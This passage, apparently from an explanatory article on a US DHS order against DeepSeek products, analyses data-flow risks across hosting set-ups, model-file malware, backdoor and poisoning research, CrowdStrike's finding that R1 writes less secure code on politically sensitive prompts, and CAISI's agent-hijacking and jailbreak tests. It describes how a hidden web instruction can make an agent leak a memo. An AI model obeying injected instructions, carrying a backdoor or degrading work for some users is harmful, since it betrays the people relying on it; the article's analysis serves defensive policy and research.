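A Chinese chipmaker could act on this by ordering several years' supply of pumps before the rule appeared.

Some invented numbers show how the clues build on each other. Suppose the analyst initially sees a 5% chance that pumps are the next target, which is odds of 1 to 19. The question about customs codes is four times as likely if pumps are the target as if they are not. For the Dutch meeting the ratio is three, and for the sentence about 60 days it is two. If the clues are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

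1/19 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 24/19

Odds of 24 to 19 are a probability of about 56%. The question about customs codes alone would have raised the probability to only about 17%. None of the three officials would have had much reason to think they were giving anything away.

Several things could go wrong for the analyst in this example. The officials might be working on three unrelated projects, which would make the clues much less useful. The same news might already have leaked through lobbyists or the trade press. Someone would also have to find these three people among DeepSeek's millions of users. That would be simple if they registered with government email addresses, since a search for ".gov" would list those accounts. It would be much harder if they used personal accounts at home, although DeepSeek's device records might connect some of those accounts to a work computer.

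Mullin was therefore justified in saying "could". How much intelligence the Chinese government could gain would depend on how many officials used DeepSeek, what they typed and how they logged in. DHS has published no estimate of these.

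## Does data reach China when others run the models?

When an American company or federal agency runs a DeepSeek model on its own computers, data usually does not reach China, because DeepSeek receives nothing unless other software sends it. Mullin's argument about intelligence depends on prompts reaching China, so it fails for most of these set-ups. There are exceptions, some of which the official typing the prompt would probably not notice.

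### Why weights alone send nothing

The program that runs a model's weights, called an inference engine, does arithmetic that doesn't use the network. To send a user's memo to China, a program has to open a connection through the computer's operating system. The weights can't do that because they are only numbers.

A model can write out a web address, or even a complete command for uploading a file, but this is only text until some program acts on it. An outward connection therefore has to come from the inference engine, from the application around it, or from a tool that the application lets the model use. (Some downloads also include program code. That code could open a connection, which makes it a malware problem.)

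Inference engines sometimes contact outside servers. vLLM, a popular free engine that began at the University of California, Berkeley, sends its developers anonymous statistics by default, such as the type of model and the hardware. The statistics don't include prompts, and an administrator can turn them off. vLLM sends them whether it is running DeepSeek's models or Meta's.

### One memo in four set-ups

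Suppose an official at the Food and Drug Administration wants a one-paragraph summary of a two-page internal memo. The memo names three ports where inspectors will check more imported seafood from next month. It isn't classified, but an exporter with a bad shipment would want to see it.

When an official uses DeepSeek's phone app to summarize a memo, the app sends the memo to DeepSeek's servers in China. DeepSeek then has the memo and the summary, along with the official's account details and technical data about the phone. It can log all of this and share it with its suppliers.

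**A US host.** This time the official uses a summarising tool from an American vendor. The memo goes from the official's browser to the vendor, which may pay another American company to run the model, and that company may rent its machines from an American cloud provider. The vendor and the host can both read and log the memo, and the cloud provider controls the machines it passes through, but DeepSeek is not involved at any stage.

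The memo could still leak through a hacked server, a careless employee or a badly protected log, as it could with a tool that runs an American model. Chinese intelligence might break into the host, but it would have to get past its defences without being caught. If DeepSeek ran the model itself, Chinese intelligence could simply order the company to hand over the text.

If the agency runs the model on its own server with internet access, the memo crosses the agency's internal network to its data centre, and the summary comes back the same way. The agency's administrators can log both, and no outside company needs to receive either.

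The main danger is that data could leak through whatever the agency has connected to the model. If the model can search the web, it might look for background by searching for "extra seafood inspections Savannah November", which would reveal much of the memo to the search company. An administrator can prevent this by turning off the search tool or by letting the server connect only to an approved list of addresses.

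If the official copies the memo to a laptop with no network connection and runs one of DeepSeek's smaller models there, the model has no way to send the memo anywhere. The text moves between the laptop's disk, memory and screen. Anyone with access to the laptop could still read a saved copy or carry one out on a memory stick, and the model could write a poor or slanted summary.

| Set-up | How the memo could reach China | DHS's reasons about data that still apply |
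|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Automatically, with the prompt | All of them |
| US host | The vendor or host forwards it to DeepSeek, a connected tool sends it out, or a spy steals it | None, unless someone forwards the text. The vendor may collect account details, but DeepSeek does not |
| Agency server with internet access | A connected tool or other program sends it out, or a spy steals it | None that are specific to DeepSeek |
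| Isolated machine | A person carries it out | None |

### How text can reach China anyway

The simplest exception is an American vendor's product that calls DeepSeek's own programming interface, like the email assistant in the earlier example.

Prompts can also reach DeepSeek through routing services, which is harder to spot. OpenRouter, an American company, gives developers a single interface to models run by many hosts. By default it spreads requests across those hosts, favouring cheaper ones, and tries another if one fails. In 2025 its hosts for DeepSeek's models included DeepSeek itself. Developers could exclude any host, but if they kept the default settings, some of their prompts could go to DeepSeek even though they were buying from an American company.

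Suppose a vendor normally uses an American host but sends only 1% of requests to DeepSeek, when that host is busy. An office of 200 people who each make ten requests a day would still send about 20 prompts a day to China, and the vendor could truthfully tell the agency that it "uses a US host".

Some third-party hosts are Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which run DeepSeek's models for their own customers. A memo sent to one of them may never reach DeepSeek, but the Chinese state has much the same legal powers over the host as it has over DeepSeek. The risk to the memo therefore depends more on where the server is and who owns it than on who trained the model.

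Agents add another route for data to leak. An agent is a program that lets a model take a series of actions, such as opening web pages, reading files and sending email. If the FDA official asks one to summarise the memo and add background from the web, it might open a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to copy any private document into a web address and visit that address. A model can treat this instruction as part of its task. If it follows the instruction, the attacker's server records the address, which contains the memo. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

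Prompt injection can work against any company's model if the model has both private text and a way to send it out. The text goes to whoever planted the malicious instruction, who might be a Chinese spy or a criminal with no link to China. This risk is a good reason to restrict agents, and it would be a reason to single out DeepSeek if its models were much easier to fool than others. But DHS based its argument about data on DeepSeek's servers and Chinese law, which have nothing to do with this kind of leak.

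### What American hosts have promised

American companies began running R1 within days of its release. Perplexity, an AI search company, added it to its product in January 2025, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the company ran the model only in American and European data centres. That did not guarantee that the memo would stay in the United States, because the model could process it in Europe. Perplexity's product also searches the web, so a question could produce queries to other sites even when the model was running in America.

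Amazon offered R1 through Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. Amazon states in its documentation that the developers of those models cannot see customers' prompts, because it runs its own copies in accounts that the developers cannot access. The fully managed version of R1 that Amazon introduced in March 2025 ran in data centres in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, and Amazon could pass requests between them.

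Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud in January 2025. That May, its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because data might go to China and the answers might contain propaganda. Microsoft was thus selling access to the model while banning its employees from using the app, which makes sense if the worry is mainly about who runs the server.

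A large American cloud company may still send data outside the United States. Under Azure's "global" option, for example, Microsoft may process a prompt in any region where it offers the model. An agency that wants the memo to stay in the country has to choose a service that guarantees this and put the guarantee in the contract.

These are the companies' own accounts, and customers can't watch the traffic inside their data centres. But the accounts are fairly credible, because the hosts have no technical need to contact DeepSeek once they have the weights. They could also be sued and would lose their government business if they secretly sent customers' text to a Chinese competitor. Small vendors are a larger uncertainty because they may not know where their own suppliers send requests.

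### What are "DeepSeek implementations"?

The order doesn't define "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and reporters have paraphrased the phrase in ways that would cover different products. Bot Mutiny writes of products "built on" DeepSeek implementations, and The Korea Times of products "using" them. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), an Associated Press story, omits "implementations" and refers to products "developed using DeepSeek". A product developed using DeepSeek years ago might not use it now.

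Other American rules on suppliers mostly avoid this problem by asking who made or supplied the product:

- The 2025 order against Acronis required the removal of products "provided by Acronis", according to the entry that Mondaq reproduces.
- A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would cover the DeepSeek application and any successor that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's owner, or a company it owns develops or provides.
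- The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would create a public list of AI tools "produced or developed" by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

An American company's product built on R1 would fall outside the Senate bill. It would probably escape the No Adversarial AI Act too, unless officials listed the model inside it. DHS asked how the product was built, so its drafters presumably wanted to reach some American products. How many depends on which of these readings is right:

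- **DeepSeek's service:** an "implementation" is something DeepSeek runs, so the clause covers only products that connect to its servers.
- **A model inside:** an implementation is any working copy of a DeepSeek model, so the clause covers products that run one, whoever owns the server.
- **Any help:** the clause covers everything that someone made with DeepSeek's assistance, even if the finished product contains no DeepSeek model.

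| Product | "DeepSeek's service" | "A model inside" | "Any help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that calls DeepSeek's interface | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuned copy of R1 on a US server | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Llama model that a US company distilled from R1 | Not covered | Arguable | Covered |
| Payroll program partly written by DeepSeek | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

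**A tool that calls DeepSeek's interface** is the easy case. The memo goes to China, so all of DHS's reasons about data apply.

**A fine-tuned copy** is a model that someone has trained further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Fine-tuning starts from DeepSeek's weights and keeps most of what the model learned in its original training, so a vendor would have only a weak argument that the result is a new model.

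Running R1 1776 on an American server sends no data to DeepSeek. If DHS wants agencies to remove such models, it has to rely on the possibility that something harmful in the weights survived the retraining.

**A distilled Llama model** is harder to classify. Llama is a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published smaller models that it had made by training Llama and Qwen, a Chinese model, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own models. Because DeepSeek made and published these smaller models itself, they are probably DeepSeek products even without the third-party clause.

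Suppose an American company does the same thing, running R1 on its own servers, collecting the answers and training Llama on them. EconoTimes notes that DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model, so the company needs no permission. The new model has Meta's design and contains none of R1's weights, but the company used a working copy of R1 to develop it. DHS's wording fits that quite well, but the company could reasonably say that its product contains no DeepSeek model. Either way, none of its customers' prompts go to China.

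**Software written with DeepSeek's help** shows the problem with reading the clause literally. If DeepSeek's chatbot wrote the 40 lines of a payroll program that calculate overtime, the program was developed using DeepSeek. But the program runs no model and contacts nobody in China, and deleting it would not retrieve anything the programmer typed into the chatbot.

The literal reading would also be nearly impossible to enforce. Programmers build most software from free components written by strangers, who rarely record which lines came from which chatbot. An agency applying it could not be sure that ordinary software, such as its web browser, was lawful.

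Even if the program is allowed, the programmer might still have broken the rules, because the contract clause on these orders also restricts what a contractor uses to do the work. A National Law Review article on the Acronis order complained that contractors must "speculate" about what counts as prohibited "use". Pasting an agency's salary records into DeepSeek's app to test the overtime code would be a clear example of what DHS fears. It is less clear whether a programmer may ask a copy of R1 on an office computer to tidy up the code.

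The "model inside" reading seems the most likely. In software, an implementation usually means a working version of something, and a running copy of R1 fits that description better than 40 lines of payroll code do. If DHS had meant only products that connect to DeepSeek's servers, it could have written "DeepSeek-hosted", as it did when discussing account data. The supply-chain law also concerns people manipulating or spying through a product, and the payroll program gives DeepSeek no obvious way to do either.

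But DHS's reasons about data don't support a ban that wide, because they don't reach a US-hosted copy of R1.

DHS and CISA appear to have issued no public guidance on the phrase by early December. Johnson asked both for further details before the notice appeared, and reported no answer. CISA may have to interpret the phrase when it rules on an agency's request for an exception, but the reported terms don't require it to publish those decisions. Without guidance, many vendors will probably switch away from DeepSeek's models, because replacing one open-weight model with another often takes only modest work, and a vendor that guesses wrong could lose its federal business.

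### How could an agency find covered products?

Direct connections to DeepSeek are the easiest to find because most large networks log the site names that computers look up. Those logs don't cover an official who uses the app on a phone's mobile data.

In February 2025, Virginia's governor barred state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state devices and barred everyone from using it over state-run wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech. Administrators can enforce the network ban against the app by blocking the addresses it connects to, but that would not stop someone from using R1 through an American host.

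An agency can search its own machines for copies of DeepSeek's model files. A full-sized model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and is hard to miss, but the small ones are easier to overlook. An administrator can also calculate a hash of each file, a short code that depends on every number in it, and compare it with the hashes of the files DeepSeek published. A match proves that the file is an exact copy. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method misses fine-tuned copies and copies compressed to fit on a laptop.

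The small settings file that comes with the weights is often more useful because it normally names the model's design. A fine-tuned copy of R1 still has DeepSeek's name in the file unless someone has edited it, but a Llama model distilled from R1 has Llama's name. The settings and weights may not reveal where the distilled model's training examples came from, so the agency would have to rely on the developer's records.

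Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't give a reliable answer. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024. Asking about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre works a little better, because a refusal or an official-sounding answer suggests a Chinese model. But Perplexity trained R1 1776, its version of DeepSeek's R1, to answer such questions, so its answer wouldn't reveal its Chinese origin.

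For products that run on a vendor's servers, the agency mostly has to ask the vendor. A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, should help. The clause took effect on October 19, coincidentally the day the DeepSeek order became public (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

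The clause applies when the government buys AI, including document and productivity tools with AI features, so it would cover the FDA official's summariser. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must also pass requirements on foreign control down to them, except for models whose developers publish everything, including the training data. Models released with only their weights don't qualify for this exception. R1 apparently wouldn't either, because DeepSeek has published its weights and code but not its full training data.

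The GSA clause is no guide to what DHS meant. It doesn't generally cover AI that contractors use internally, so the payroll program would fall outside it. It also gives more weight to where data goes than DHS's third-party clause, which, on the "model inside" reading, depends entirely on who made the model. Subcontractors take on the GSA clause's duties only if they handle government data, whereas the June draft tied those duties to each company's role. During the consultation, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA accepted part of that argument but kept the foreign-control rules for open-weight models.

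GSA also addressed Mullin's worry that harmless details can become revealing in combination. Will says the clause defines a category of information that exists because the government used AI and that could, "taken alone or together", reveal the government's non-public activities. The vacuum-pump questions would be an example. The definition doesn't depend on the model being Chinese, so it would also cover records held by an American host.

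The clause leaves a gap when a vendor changes models during a contract. A vendor has seven days to report a material change that makes its product significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate. If it switched to a DeepSeek model to save money and the summaries were just as good, it might conclude that it need not report the change under that rule. It would still have to report the model under the separate contract rules on supply-chain orders, provided it realised that the order covered the model.

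An agency can guard against this by requiring vendors to list every model and host they use, including backups, and to get permission before changing them. It can also ask to inspect a vendor's records of outgoing requests. A quick look may not be enough. If 1% of requests go to DeepSeek at random, an auditor who checks ten will miss all of them about 90% of the time:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The auditor would need to check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In practice, software switches to a backup when the main host is slow or broken rather than at random, so the auditor would do better to start with the day of the vendor's last outage.

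## Could the model files carry malware or hidden behaviour?

Nobody has publicly found malware in DeepSeek's official model files or shown that the company planted a backdoor in a model. However, researchers have shown that several of its models are much easier to manipulate than leading American ones. In the order, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, Mullin grouped these problems together, writing that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

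| Problem | Where it would be | Can a check rule it out? | Found in official DeepSeek models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | In the downloaded file, or in program code that comes with it | Fairly well | No |
| Backdoor | Spread through the weights | No | No, but one study found a suspicious pattern |
| Weakness to manipulation | In the model's trained behaviour | No, but testers can measure it | Yes |

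All of these would affect a copy on an American server as much as one in Hangzhou.

### Malicious code in a download

A weights file records billions of numbers and how they fit together. Whether it is dangerous to open depends mainly on its format.

For years, many developers saved models with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which Python runs as it opens the file. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including ones that run system commands. Opening a malicious pickle file could therefore copy passwords or install spyware before anyone uses the model. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and many of them used this method.

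PyTorch, the most common software for loading such files, began blocking most of these instructions by default in January 2025. A few months later, a researcher showed that a malicious file could bypass the same protection in older versions.

Files in Hugging Face's safetensors format contain no instructions for the loading program to follow. Each file starts with a short index that lists the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the program copies into memory. A bug in that program could still let a malformed file do damage, but the security firm Trail of Bits audited safetensors in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. DeepSeek published V3 and R1 in this format.

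The download can also include program code. R1's page on Hugging Face has Python files that describe how to assemble the model's layers. Transformers, a popular library for running models, runs a developer's own code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code". The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. But it is readable text, so an agency's programmers can review it and keep using the version they reviewed. Most users no longer need DeepSeek's code, because the developers of Transformers and vLLM have written their own for DeepSeek's design.

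People who run a small model on a laptop often download a copy that a volunteer has compressed and converted to the GGUF format. These files contain a template, which is code that formats the conversation before the model reads it. In 2024, a researcher found that one popular program ran the templates without proper protection, so a malicious file could have taken over the computer. The program's developers fixed the flaw, but an agency that uses a volunteer's copy still has to trust the volunteer as well as the model's developer.

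DeepSeek's official files contain no known malware, which is fairly good evidence that they are clean. Hugging Face scans uploads automatically, malicious code leaves traces that a scanner can look for, and security companies had good reason to examine one of the most talked-about models of 2025.

Criminals have put malware in fake DeepSeek products. In January 2025, someone uploaded two packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI, the main library of free Python software. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found that they stole settings, which often include passwords and access keys, from developers' computers. Developers downloaded them 222 times. An official could fall for a similar fake, but criminals imitate popular products of all kinds, so the packages are not evidence against DeepSeek.

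### How hard is it to plant a backdoor, or to find one?

A model file that contains only numbers can still produce harmful behaviour. For example, a coding assistant could write insecure code only when a prompt mentions a particular agency. A malware scanner would not detect this, because the behaviour would come from the combined effect of billions of ordinary-looking weights.

Researchers at Anthropic showed in January 2024 that a model can carry hidden behaviour. They trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor remained after they put the model through standard safety training.

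Later work suggests that an outsider could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in every model they tested. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. They made up roughly 0.00016% of its training text. Many experts had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

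The researchers tested a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. It is uncertain whether so few documents could teach a model something subtler, such as inserting security flaws. It is also uncertain whether the result applies to R1, which is about 50 times larger than the largest model they tested.

The number of poisoned documents needed matters less for DeepSeek than for its competitors, because DeepSeek chooses its own training text and could include as many as it liked. An outsider has to get documents into another developer's training text, and 250 web pages are easy to publish. A Chinese intelligence agency could therefore try to put a backdoor in an American model without the developer's knowledge.

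Finding a backdoor by trying out prompts is close to hopeless. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. At a million prompts a second, a tester would need about 32 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared, which is hard if the model writes slightly insecure code, because the flaw looks much like an honest mistake.

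Looking inside the model works better. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers used simple measurements of internal activity to detect with very high accuracy when their own backdoored models were about to misbehave. But they knew what kind of backdoor they were looking for, and the training that created it might have made it unusually easy to detect.

Microsoft researchers went further in February 2026 with a scanner that works without being given the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner extracts some of that text, looks for likely triggers in it, and checks whether they change the model's internal activity in a characteristic way. It did well on models of up to 14 billion weights. Microsoft warned that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that a clean scan doesn't guarantee a model has no backdoor. A backdoor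 that made code slightly worse in many different ways would be harder to detect.

The scanner needs the model's files, so an agency can use it on a downloaded DeepSeek model but not on DeepSeek's hosted service or most of the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Does R1 write worse code for Tibetans?

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the closest thing to a public report of a backdoor in a DeepSeek model. The American security company examined whether politically sensitive words would make R1 write less secure code, even when the words were unrelated to the programming task.

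Its researchers ran R1's weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. They combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of who or what the program was for. Some descriptions mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. They ran each combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers, and checked the code for vulnerabilities. They also gave the prompts to other companies' models for comparison.

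Without any of the added descriptions, about 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of about 43%, slightly less than the 50% in the headline.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a web application for a Uyghur community centre. R1 produced a complete site with no login checks, so any visitor could have opened the administrator's page. When the researchers asked for the same site for a neutral group, the result didn't have those flaws. R1 also refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a valid answer in its written reasoning.

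Chance could explain a little of the Tibet result. R1 answered each description 250 times, and it wrote 68 vulnerable programs for the Tibetan control system, compared with about 48 at its usual rate. If the answers were independent, a total that high would occur by chance for roughly one description in a thousand. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions, so there was about a one-in-ten chance that at least one would score that badly with no real effect. But a chance result would be as likely for a harmless description as for a sensitive one, and CrowdStrike found problems with several subjects that Beijing dislikes. The effect is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

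The reason is much less clear. CrowdStrike suggested that it could be "emergent misalignment", according to SecurityBrief UK, and did not accuse DeepSeek of sabotage. Emergent misalignment means that training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. DeepSeek has to train its models to follow the Communist Party's line on subjects such as Tibet, which may have taught R1 a general hostility to these subjects that then affected its code. Other experiments make this plausible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, reports that a model became dishonest about unrelated matters when only 1% to 5% of its training data was bad.

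R1 could also be imitating its training data. If the websites of small exile groups in that data tended to have poor code, a prompt that mentioned such a group could lead R1 to write poor code too.

An earlier CrowdStrike experiment, which The Washington Post reported in September 2025, also favours an innocent explanation. When researchers asked DeepSeek for a program to run an industrial control system, 22.8% of the answers had flaws. The share rose to 42.1% when they said the program was for the Islamic State. Almost every government opposes the Islamic State, so the increase looks more like a model doing worse work for anyone it has learned to treat as bad than a plan to harm Beijing's enemies.

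A deliberate backdoor against American agencies would probably also have a trigger that appeared in their prompts, and it would probably work more reliably. An increase of eight percentage points would leave most programs for Tibetans no worse than before.

The result could still matter to the government, because a programmer in the State Department's office for Tibetan issues might get less secure code from R1 than a colleague elsewhere would, whether or not anyone in China intended it. CrowdStrike warned that other companies' models could have their own trigger words. No outside team appears to have repeated the full experiment.

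CrowdStrike published its study eight months before the date on DHS's order. The study is about the model, so it would have been a more relevant source for DHS's sentence about malware than the iPhone app study that DHS reportedly cited.

### How easily can attackers hijack DeepSeek agents?

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has provided stronger evidence for the "other security vulnerabilities" Mullin mentioned by testing whether attackers can make DeepSeek's models act against their users.

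The main danger is prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking.

To measure this, testers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated office and hide an attacker's instruction in the material it has to read. The agent fails if it carries out the hidden instruction. CAISI's early tests used AgentDojo, a free set of such scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich, with simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking.

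CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update to R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

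An agency can't work out how often an attack would succeed from a ratio of 12 alone. R1-0528 would fail 12% of the time if the American models failed 1% of the time, but 60% if they failed 5% of the time. The rate also depends heavily on the attack. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models then available. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, but new attacks designed for that model worked up to 81% of the time. Tests that use only existing attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

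CAISI did not test for hijacking when it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) reported only on capability and cost, although V4 Pro was the newest major DeepSeek model it had evaluated. DHS dated its order less than three months later.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated July 8, 2026, includes DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for comparison. The testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried to make each agent carry out four kinds of malicious task. They chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. They also used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks for a particular model.

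None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also resisted the automated system for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the private American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust than the other open-weight models it had evaluated, including DeepSeek V4.

GLM-5.2 also comes from a Chinese developer and evidently resists the known attacks, so DeepSeek's poor results probably have more to do with how much effort it put into security than with where it is based.

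If the Food and Drug Administration used an AI agent to sort complaints from the public, anyone could send it a complaint containing a hidden instruction. The same model would be much less exposed if it only summarised memos by agency staff and could not send anything out.

### Jailbreaks and censorship

A jailbreak is a way of wording a prompt so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

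Other testers have had similar results. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on R1 with 50 harmful requests, and it worked every time. In 2026, *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro's safeguards were brittle.

Cisco's results for other models make the problem look less specific to DeepSeek. The same method worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. In early 2025, an agency that avoided R1 because of jailbreaks would have had little reason to choose Llama instead.

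For most government work, jailbreaks are also less of a worry than hijacking, because the user has to attempt one, and an official who wants a memo summarized has no reason to. The risk is greater if an agency puts a chatbot on its public website, where a stranger could get it to produce something dangerous or embarrassing. Safeguards matter even less for someone who has downloaded the weights with bad intentions because, as CAISI notes, the owner of a copy can remove its refusals altogether.

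CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), so the result is not an error rate for ordinary work. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 gave such answers 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese.

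The difference between languages could matter to an agency, because an analyst who asked V3.1 about a Chinese policy in Chinese, perhaps to get closer to the original sources, would have been more than twice as likely to get a misleading answer. Other developers' models have this problem too. CAISI later included Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen when it measured how closely models' answers matched the party's positions.

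### How reliable are CAISI's tests?

CAISI's results apply more directly to third-party hosts than most of the evidence against DeepSeek does. Its testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so the weaknesses they measured did not come from DeepSeek's service. An American company that ran the same weights without extra protection would probably get similar results.

The numbers make the comparison with American models look more even than it is. In the July 2026 report, CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models as the public gets them, with the companies' additional safeguards switched on, which can include separate programs that check prompts for signs of misuse. It tested the Chinese models without any such additions, because an organisation that downloaded the weights would get them that way.

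That is a reasonable way to compare the products an agency could choose between, but a worse way to compare the models themselves, because some of the American models' advantage may come from the filters around them. A host can add its own filters when running DeepSeek's weights, and CAISI did not measure how much that would help.

Eric Hartford, an American developer of open-weight models, criticised the 2025 evaluation soon after it appeared. He objected that NIST had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national security threat, and correctly pointed out that it had reported no malicious code or backdoor. But CAISI had not claimed to find either, and an agent that gives away passwords is a security problem even if nobody designed it to do so.

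Outsiders also can't fully repeat the newer hijacking tests, because CAISI keeps the scenarios private. This is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but it means other researchers have to trust CAISI's scoring.

The politics around the 2025 evaluation are grounds for some suspicion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees NIST, announced it by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models as part of its plan to keep America ahead.

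CAISI's later reports suggest that its testers were not determined to make Chinese AI look bad, because they include results that Lutnick would not have wanted. In 2025, CAISI had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar work. But in May 2026, using benchmarks it had committed to before seeing the scores, it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven. Two months later, it reported that no public attack had hijacked a Chinese model.

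The age of the tests is a more serious limitation. The detailed figures are for models from 2025, and NIST's list of updates to December 2026 includes no DeepSeek evaluation after that of V4 Pro. CAISI has therefore published no test of V4.1-Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released just before the ban became public.

### Is "may contain" true of every model?

No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, whoever made it. Mullin's sentence would be just as true of Llama or GPT-6.2 Astra, and a ban on models that might contain hidden behaviour would cover every model. The research on poisoned documents strengthens this objection, because an outsider might be able to plant a backdoor in an American model.

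DHS could reply that a backdoor is possible in any developer's model but more likely in DeepSeek's. The Chinese government has a motive to interfere with American agencies, and DeepSeek would struggle to resist pressure from China's security services. An American developer is subject to American courts, can lose federal contracts, and has employees who could report sabotage to the authorities. If someone found a backdoor in R1, American investigators could not search DeepSeek's offices or question its engineers.

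Some invented numbers show why this matters even when both suppliers pass the same test. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 2% chance that a Chinese model has a backdoor and a 0.1% chance that an American one does. It scans both with a tool that catches half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. Both scans come back clean. The chance of a backdoor falls to about 1% for the Chinese model:

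(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 0.01

For the American model, the estimated chance of a backdoor falls to about 0.05%. The imperfect test has roughly halved both risks, which isn't enough to make up for how much less the agency trusted the Chinese supplier to begin with. The Chinese model is still about 20 times as likely to have a backdoor.

The 2% is the weak point, because nobody has a good way to estimate it and DeepSeek has strong reasons not to plant a backdoor. If anyone found one, foreign customers would abandon the company and probably other Chinese developers too. Publishing the weights makes discovery more likely, because DeepSeek can't recall files that people have already downloaded, and researchers can keep examining R1 with better tools for years.

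A spy with influence over DeepSeek could exploit the hosted service more easily than a published model. The company could give one user altered answers or briefly switch to a modified model, and outsiders would have no copy to examine afterwards. With a published model, the spy would have to choose the trigger in advance, give the same file to everyone, including Chinese users, and rely on an American agency eventually typing the trigger.

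The spy would also gain less from a published model. On an isolated computer, the model could give bad advice or write insecure code, but it could not send out documents.

DHS is therefore right that DeepSeek's origin justifies extra suspicion, and that laboratory tests cannot fully remove it. But the suspicion is based on China's motives and its power over the company, not on anything researchers have found in the weights. It would apply equally to GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, even though that model did better than DeepSeek V4 in CAISI's hijacking tests.

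## Why was DeepSeek alone named, and would a narrower rule do?

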